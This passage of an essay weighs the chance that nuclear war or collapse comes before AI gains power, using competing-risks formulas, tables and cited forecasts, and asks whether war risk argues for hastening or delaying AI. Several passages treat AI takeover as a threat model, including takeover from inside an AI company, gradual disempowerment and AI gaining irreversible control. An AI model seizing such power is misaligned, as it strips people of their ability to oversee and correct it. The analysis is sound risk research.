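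These are the highest results so far, and the forecasts behind them probably underestimate the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have worked well to expect what company leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

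The institute's own panel showed the same tendency during the survey. Panellists predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would take a person between three and four hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a reason to give the twenty-year wait less than a third of the weight, although an error about software tasks over a few months does not prove that a forecast for 2050 is wrong.

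The estimate should give some weight to a very long wait for AI. When war is rare, the chance that it comes first is close to *w* multiplied by the average wait for AI, and even a small chance of a very long wait can raise that average greatly. In Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder, the 10% chance of a date after October 2070 alone adds at least 4.4 years to the average wait. If the coder's arrival had a constant rate and the same median, the entire average would be only 4.9 years.

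The calculation may also count war twice. The formula requires an estimate of when AI would arrive if no war intervened. Lifland and colleagues assume no interruptions, but the institute's question did not exclude wars, so some panellists may have chosen later dates because they expected one. This would make the 9% too high, though probably only slightly.

### Adding a delay before AI gains power

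So far the calculation has stopped when AI becomes capable. Institutions may take years to hand over real power, and a war during those years would still come first. If the delay is *L* years, the chance of war before AI gains power is

1 − [*a*/(*w* + *a*)] × e^(−*wL*)

The part in square brackets is the chance that AI becomes capable before a war. The last part is the chance that no war happens during the delay.

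With a five-year wait for the capability and ten more years before AI gains power, the chance that war comes first is 4.3% at the median expert rate and 15.6% at 1% a year. Without the ten-year delay, the figures are 1.8% and 6.7%. The delay adds about ten years of war risk however soon the capability arrives, so it makes the largest proportional difference for people who expect the capability soonest. With a two-year wait, it raises the chance from 0.7% to 3.2% at the median expert rate.

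The delay to use depends on the kind of power. A takeover that started inside an AI company might follow almost at once. Gradual disempowerment could easily take thirty years. With a five-year wait, the chance of war coming first would then be 9% at the median expert rate, or 31% at 1% a year. Even in that slow case, AI is more likely to come first, provided that it eventually gains power.

### When war becomes more likely because of AI

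The two rates are unlikely to be constant or independent, and Kreps expects the years before AGI to be especially dangerous. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the AI race makes nuclear catastrophe five times as likely, at 1.28% a year. With a five-year wait and no delay before AI gains power, the chance that war comes first then rises from 1.8% to 8.5%. Adding a ten-year delay raises it to 19%.

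The multiplier of five is arbitrary and probably pessimistic. Metaculus users give an 8% chance of a third world war by five years after AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2033, that means an 8% chance by 2038, or about 0.7% a year. Even if every world war killed more than 10 million people with nuclear weapons, this would be less than three times the experts' rate for nuclear catastrophe.

The added danger might also last only a short time. Suppose AI will arrive in exactly five years, and the race makes nuclear catastrophe five times as likely in only the last two. The chance of catastrophe before AI arrives is then 3.3%, compared with 1.3% if the rate never rises and 6.2% if it is five times as high for all five years.

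War could still come first even after someone builds AGI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the main dangers, including preventive war, could arise at many stages of AI development, some of them long after AGI exists. If the rate of war rose fivefold only once AI became capable, and AI then took ten years to gain power, the chance that war came first would be 14%, more than three times the chance for the same delay in a calm world. People who expect a long delay should therefore be very concerned about how dangerous those years would be.

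Fast AI progress may also raise the risk of war, because a sudden shift in power is harder to bargain over. This would offset some of the effect of having less time for war to come first, but not necessarily all of it. For example, war has a 3.6% chance of coming first with a two-year wait and five times the normal rate of war, compared with 6.9% with a twenty-year wait and the normal rate.

Other wars would have little to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict over Taiwan could start before either side takes the prospect of AGI seriously. It cites China's military build-up, its barges for landing troops, and its exercises that use civilian ferries. Such a war would fit the assumption of independence fairly well, at least until it disrupted the supply of chips.

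The *AI 2027* tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, give some evidence about the order of events. Most games end with superintelligence being developed. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a third world war. These results support the calculation only weakly. The games start when AI is already close to automating research, which leaves players little time to start a war before superintelligence arrives, and the organisers believe superintelligence is near.

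### From nuclear catastrophe to collapse

All these results are for a war that kills at least 10 million people. The chance that civilisation collapses before AI gains power is each result multiplied by the chance that such a war would cause collapse, which nobody has measured.

One estimate of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would lead to collapse uses the experts' views on who would fight. They attributed a little under a quarter of the risk of nuclear catastrophe to conflict between Russia and NATO, and about an eighth to conflict between the United States and China. If collapse would follow 60% of nuclear catastrophes between Russia and NATO, 40% of those between the United States and China, and 10% of all others, including those in Korea and South Asia, it would follow about 25% overall. These assumed rates of collapse are judgements, though they fit the evidence that a full exchange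 between the largest arsenals would be far more destructive than a regional war.

Comparing two surveys gives a higher estimate. The nuclear specialists surveyed in 2022 gave a rate of about 0.12% a year for a war that kills a tenth of humanity, and the experts surveyed in 2024 gave about 0.25% for one that kills 10 million people. If every war of the first kind causes collapse and no smaller war does, about half of nuclear catastrophes would end in collapse. This is also a rough guess, because the surveys had different participants.

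| Assumptions | Nuclear catastrophe first | Collapse first, if 25% of catastrophes cause it | Collapse first, if 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256% a year, AI in 2 years | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.256% a year, AI in 5 years | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| The same, with a 10-year delay before AI gains power | 4.3% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Five times the rate of war, AI in 5 years, no delay | 8.5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
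| 1% a year, AI in 5 years, 10-year delay | 15.6% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 1% a year, AI in 20 years, no delay | 22% | 5.6% | 11% |

Multiplying in this way gives a slightly low answer, because a second nuclear war could cause collapse even if the first did not. In the last row, allowing for further wars raises the estimate from 11% to about 13%. A war that left industry standing in most of the world might also delay AI by ten years or so, leaving more time for another war. But both wars would have to happen before AI arrived, which is unlikely unless the annual rate of nuclear war is high.

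The table assumes that AI eventually gains power, but governments could keep control of capable AI indefinitely. Comparing the chances of AI gaining power and of collapse by a fixed date avoids this assumption. If the rate of nuclear catastrophe is 0.256% a year and a quarter of catastrophes cause collapse, the rate of collapse is 0.064% a year, which gives a 1.2% chance of collapse by the end of 2045. If the rate of catastrophe is 1% a year and half of catastrophes cause collapse, the chance is 9%. AI is more likely to come first if its chance of gaining power by the end of 2045 is higher than the chance of collapse.

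AI probably passes this test easily for control of major resources that people could still take back. Suppose the median wait for capable AI is five years, and that AI then takes ten years to gain control and does so in only half of the cases where it could. The chance that it gains control by the end of 2045 is still about 35%. If AGI instead arrives on the dates given by the institute's median expert, the chance falls to about 7%. That is well above 1.2% but below 9%, so war is more likely to come first if AI is slow, institutions are cautious and the world is dangerous.

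The comparison is much closer if power means irreversible control. Christiano estimates roughly even odds of a takeover within three years if AI develops at full speed, which would make an AI takeover far more likely to come first. At the other extreme, the sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration gave an existential catastrophe caused by AI a 0.12% chance by 2100. If they are right, war is more likely to cause collapse than AI is to gain irreversible control, but by far the most likely outcome is that neither happens.

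### The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders

The fullest published attempt to combine war with AI timelines gives war a much larger role. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all human work, including physical work, cheaply and on a large scale. The estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions that would all have to hold. Five concern algorithms, faster learning, the cost of running AI, robots, and the production of chips and electricity, and together they have about a 1% chance. The other five are avoiding interruptions from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression, with a 38% chance of avoiding them all.

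For war, they put the chance of a severe conflict by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a conflict would delay AGI past their deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war delays AGI that long. A 40% chance by 2042, spread evenly, is about 2.6% a year, ten times the nuclear experts' median annual estimate for a catastrophe.

The difference is mostly one of definition. A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of AI chips without a nuclear explosion. The nuclear experts thought there was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, or about 5% a year. At that rate, and with a median wait of five years for advanced AI, the competing-risks formula gives a 27% chance that an invasion comes first. So it is quite plausible that war will interrupt AI development, but much less likely that it will destroy the civilisation that AI needs.

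Delay and collapse are easy to confuse in this estimate because either could make AI miss the 2043 deadline. Suppose an invasion of Taiwan sets AI back by four years without causing collapse. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2041, it arrives in 2045, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would count it as derailed. If it would otherwise have arrived in 2029, it arrives in 2033 and still meets the deadline.

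The 75% made more sense in 2023 than it does now. The technical conditions had only a 1% chance of holding by 2043, so in most futures where they held, AGI would have arrived only just in time, and a short delay would have made it miss the date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI much sooner to use a lower figure. If AGI is due at the end of 2031, their rate of war gives a 12% chance of a severe war before then. That war would have to delay AGI by more than a decade to push it past 2043. If one severe war in ten did so, the chance of derailment would be about 1%, compared with their 30%.

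Others criticised the method of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* in an online forum discussion of the paper. One commenter considered a 30% chance of derailment reasonable if chip production stayed concentrated in Taiwan. But one of the paper's conditions for transformative AGI was a huge expansion of chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that its figure might rely too heavily on where factories were in 2023. This objection will be stronger once TSMC's new Arizona factories are running.

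The same commenter pointed out that the paper allowed for events that might delay AI but not for equally dramatic ones that might speed it up, such as an international race or a surge of investment. Giving each of three such events a 5% chance raised the probability of AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to 14%. That calculation assumes any one of them would be enough to bring AGI by then, which is generous when AGI might otherwise be decades away. Still, the reply called including such events "very reasonable".

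Some of the wars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted as obstacles might bring AI power closer. Another participant guessed there was a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war began by 2030, since a government project would then have time to produce results.

AI progress since 2023 has weakened the technical half of the paper's argument more than the half about war. The paper's side of the discussion expected AI systems that would speed up progress by 2030 and 2035, and METR found AI doing so at Anthropic in 2026. Transformative AGI, as the paper defines it, may still be many years away, because it requires cheap robots that can do most physical work and the industrial capacity to run AI in every job, and both are still some way off. But AI could gain power before such robots exist, so war has less time to come first than the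 paper's deadline suggests.

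## Whether the danger of war is a reason to hasten or delay AI

Building AI sooner would leave less time for a war to wreck civilisation first, but also less time to make AI safe. The choice became a practical one in 2026, when people inside the AI industry called for ways to control the pace of development. If the median expert forecast is right, the danger of nuclear war is a weak reason to hurry. It is a stronger reason for people who think AI is fairly safe or who expect war soon.

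### State risks and step risks

Most of the argument depends on the distinction between state risks and step risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in his book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a particular condition, so it grows with the time spent in that condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and it generally does not grow with the time the move takes.

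Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk. At 0.256% a year, the rate implied by the nuclear experts' median forecast, the chance of nuclear catastrophe is 2.5% over ten years and 12% over fifty. Creating superintelligence is mostly a step risk, because people are most likely to lose control of it when they first build or release it. Waiting reduces that risk only if they use the time to prepare. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before AI were low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a big part of why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware.

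Some people argue that preventing nuclear war, or any other disaster unrelated to AI, matters less if transformative AI is close, because the disaster has less time to happen first. If nuclear war has a 0.5% chance each year, the chance that it comes before transformative AI is 22% if AI is 50 years away, but only 7% if AI is 15 years away.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on AI either ending the nuclear danger or making it irrelevant. If missiles are just as dangerous after AI arrives, a treaty signed today will still be useful. Countries, religions and political ideas from before the Industrial Revolution lasted long after it, and arms control might last in the same way. The argument also doesn't justify speeding AI up, because it leaves out the risk from AI itself.

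### AI as a way out of the nuclear age

A bolder argument is that humanity cannot live with nuclear weapons indefinitely and that AI is the best way out. It holds that financial crises, climate change and political instability would not end civilisation by themselves, but they make war more likely, and a war can become nuclear. For about 25 years after the Cold War, the danger seemed to be fading. Wealth depended more on skills and technology than on land, so conquest was less profitable, and trade and personal ties connected the elites of rival countries. Then Xi Jinping concentrated power in his own hands, Russia invaded Ukraine and North Korea expanded its arsenal. On this view, a peace that can break down within ten years is too fragile when countries have nuclear weapons, and autocracies have no natural path to a safer peace.

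Superhuman AI is supposed to prevent war where politics has failed to. It could predict the effects of policies better than any government, and people might trust it to be fair because it would not belong to any nation. Countries that followed its advice would do so well that others would have to copy them. Less capable AI could also help by speeding up work on missile defence, artificial food for a nuclear winter, and small factories and power stations that would leave an enemy fewer large targets.

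One weakness of the argument for hastening AI is that the risk of war accumulates slowly. At any constant annual risk, a catastrophe will happen eventually, but at 0.256% a year it takes about 270 years to become more likely than not. This is a reason to build safe AI at some point, but not to rush. If AI would arrive in five years anyway, building it tomorrow would avoid only about 1.3 percentage points of nuclear risk.

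The political part of the argument has a more serious problem, which is that a rival might attack to stop a country from completing an AI that would give it a decisive advantage. The AI might not be impartial either. A government that trained one would probably want it to share that government's aims, and rivals would have little reason to believe assurances that it did not. Building an AI that both the United States and China could trust would require a lot of safety research and diplomacy, and hurrying would leave less time for that work.

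Supporters of this argument also point out that astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. If AI often destroyed the species that built it, some of those AIs might have spread between the stars, where astronomers could notice them. A species that destroyed itself in a nuclear war would leave nothing to notice, so supporters infer that nuclear war may be the more common end. But the lack of signs may only mean that life is rare. Even the largest modelled nuclear war would probably leave more than a billion people alive, so war could explain the lack of signs only if survivors almost never recovered.

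### Speeding up technology in general

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They assume the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. Because technology passes through each level once, faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. The total risk therefore falls, or stays the same if disaster was certain anyway. In one example, where the risk starts at 0.1% a year, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

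Step risks are different, because moving faster may make each year more dangerous. If doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ*, it multiplies the total risk by 2^(*ζ* − 1), because it also halves the number of years. Speed therefore makes no difference to the total risk if *ζ* is 1, but doubling the speed doubles the total risk if *ζ* is 2. Nobody has measured *ζ* for AI, but it is probably above 1 if haste makes developers skip safety tests.

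In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero. This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but it provides little support for racing to build superintelligence. Their conclusion is about technology as a whole, and they show that an avoidable catastrophe can become certain if dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace. Speeding up AI alone could have this effect. Their results also depend partly on governments spending more on safety as societies grow richer.

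### What a year's delay gains and costs

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compares how much risk from AI another year of waiting would remove with how much risk from other dangers it would add. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to learn how to make one safe. If they progress steadily, each year of work lowers the risk by one percentage point. He uses Toby Ord's estimates, which imply that nuclear war, environmental damage and the other state risks (those that accumulate over time) together add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, so delay removes more than 300 times as much risk as it adds. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks humanity could wait 1,000 years for superintelligence without much added risk.

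He does not recommend waiting that long, because other new technologies bring step risks of their own. By Ord's estimates, the risks from engineered pandemics and other future technology add up to about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. A safe superintelligence might protect people from these dangers, so a long delay could do more harm than good.

The comparison with nuclear war looks so one-sided partly because McAleese counts only existential catastrophes. A war that killed a billion people would count for nothing if civilisation eventually recovered. A simple test includes such wars. One year's delay is worthwhile if

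*g* > *w* × *h*

where *g* is how far the delay lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, *w* is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe in a year, and *h* is the harm of a nuclear catastrophe divided by the harm of an AI one. The table gives the smallest reduction in AI risk, in percentage points, that would justify a year's delay:

| Harm of a nuclear catastrophe compared with an AI one | War risk of 0.05% a year | War risk of 0.256% a year | War risk of 1% a year |
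|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 0.05 | 0.256 | 1 |
| A quarter as bad | 0.013 | 0.064 | 0.25 |
| A tenth as bad | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.1 |
| A hundredth as bad | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.01 |

The second row would suit someone who cares only about collapse, considers it as bad as an AI catastrophe, and expects a quarter of nuclear catastrophes to cause it. All the figures assume that AI would end the nuclear danger as soon as it arrived, which favours the case for haste. If AI removed only half of the danger, the figures would be half as large.

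McAleese's one point is more than enough everywhere except the top right corner, where it is exactly enough. At the experts' median rate, it is about four times what is needed even if the two catastrophes are equally bad. But one point is a guess, and the true figure depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If that risk is 10%, the gain is one point. If it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction from AI by 2100, the gain is only 0.038 points. At the experts' median rate, delay would then be worthwhile only if a nuclear catastrophe was less than about 15% as bad as an AI one. People who think AI is very safe therefore have a coherent reason to want it sooner, provided they also expect it to be good at preventing war.

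### When to stop waiting

Delay becomes less useful as AI gets safer, since there is less risk left to remove. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a simple model that finds the best time to stop. Suppose safety work reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, *p*, at a constant rate *r*. The chance of surviving both dangers is highest if people launch the AI when

*p* = *w*/(*w* + *r*)

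If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105. If *w* is 0.256% and a nuclear catastrophe is assumed to be as bad as an AI catastrophe, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to 2.4%, after about 20 years. If the chance of war is 1% each year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to 8.7%, after about eight years. A government that fears attack would therefore accept a more dangerous AI than a government that feels secure would, although the rest of the world would share the risk.

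Bostrom's own calculations support far shorter delays, because he considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that superintelligence could cure diseases and ageing, raising the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. The main harm from waiting is then the death of 2.5% of people each year. With the same 20% risk and the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of about eight months instead of 20 years. His case for speed rests almost entirely on illness and old age, since adding a 0.256% annual chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity shortens the wait by only about a month.

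A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* says the paper's calculation has "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more complete view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

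Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before releasing it fully. Researchers could learn much more about safety once they had the actual system to test.

### If the race itself makes war more likely

The years just before and after AGI may also be the most dangerous time to pause. Bostrom warns that AI close to AGI could raise the stakes between governments enough to cause a major war, which is a reason to keep the pause short. If the race makes nuclear catastrophe five times as likely, at 1.28% a year, a three-month pause adds about 0.32 percentage points of risk instead of 0.064. The pause could still be worthwhile if safety work also went five times as fast.

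A delay can also change how dangerous the race is. For example, a race that lasts two more years might carry a total nuclear risk of about 2.6%. If the two sides agreed to a one-year pause that returned the danger of war to normal for all three years, the total would fall to about 0.8%. If the agreement did not reduce the yearly danger and only made the race a year longer, the total would rise to about 3.8%. Attempting such an agreement would therefore make war less likely only if it had a better than 42% chance of success, although the extra safety work might justify it at lower odds.

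Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. Countries might accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict over it. An exemption for national security might move AI development into military projects. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify their competition. He sees fewer such dangers if the leading developer gives up part of its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

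Shortening a race to build AI from four years to two reduces the total danger of war only if the danger in each year less than doubles. The yearly danger might more than double, because rivals find a sudden shift in power harder to bargain over than a gradual one. Fear of war is therefore a poor reason for one country to race ahead of another, even if it would be a fair reason for all countries to want safe AI sooner.

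### How survivors of a war might build AI

A war before AI arrives could also change how safely people build it later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that war tends to speed up technology, make governments accept more risk and leave them too hostile to cooperate. The history of nuclear weapons supports this. India's programme grew out of its conflict with China, Pakistan's out of the 1971 war with India, and Israel's out of conflicts with its neighbours. McAleese likewise thinks war could increase the risk from AI by making it harder for countries and companies to agree on safety.

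Survivors might instead be more careful. After the First World War, governments banned the use of poison gas, and in the next war armies in Europe mostly did not use it on the battlefield. But after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, and both built enormous arsenals. AI resembles nuclear weapons more than gas, because governments may expect it to decide who wins. Survivors would probably be more cautious if they blamed the war on an accident, especially one involving AI, than if they blamed an enemy who was still armed.

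Survivors of a collapse might also have lost much of what people now know about AI safety. Few people specialise in it, and most of their work exists only on computers, whose drives can fail after years without power or maintenance. But the most important ideas might fit in a small book, and survivors would have good reason to look for old AI research, since it could also show investors which methods had worked. So once survivors could make advanced chips again, they might develop AI faster than people did the first time.

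The break-even test can include these effects by changing the harm assigned to a nuclear catastrophe. Suppose someone considers it a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe, and expects AI to carry a 10% risk if there is no war. If reckless survivors would raise that risk to 20%, the war's total harm would double, and so would the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay, from 0.026 to 0.051 percentage points. If careful survivors would halve the risk from AI, the required reduction would fall to 0.013 points. All three figures are far below McAleese's one percentage point.

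War could also destroy safely built AI systems and the knowledge behind them, and later generations would then have to take the risk of building AI again. If each attempt carried a 10% risk, and there were a 10% chance of one such setback after a first success, the total risk from AI would be 10.9%. Storing printed copies of the main safety research in several countries would be a cheap way to make a second attempt less dangerous.
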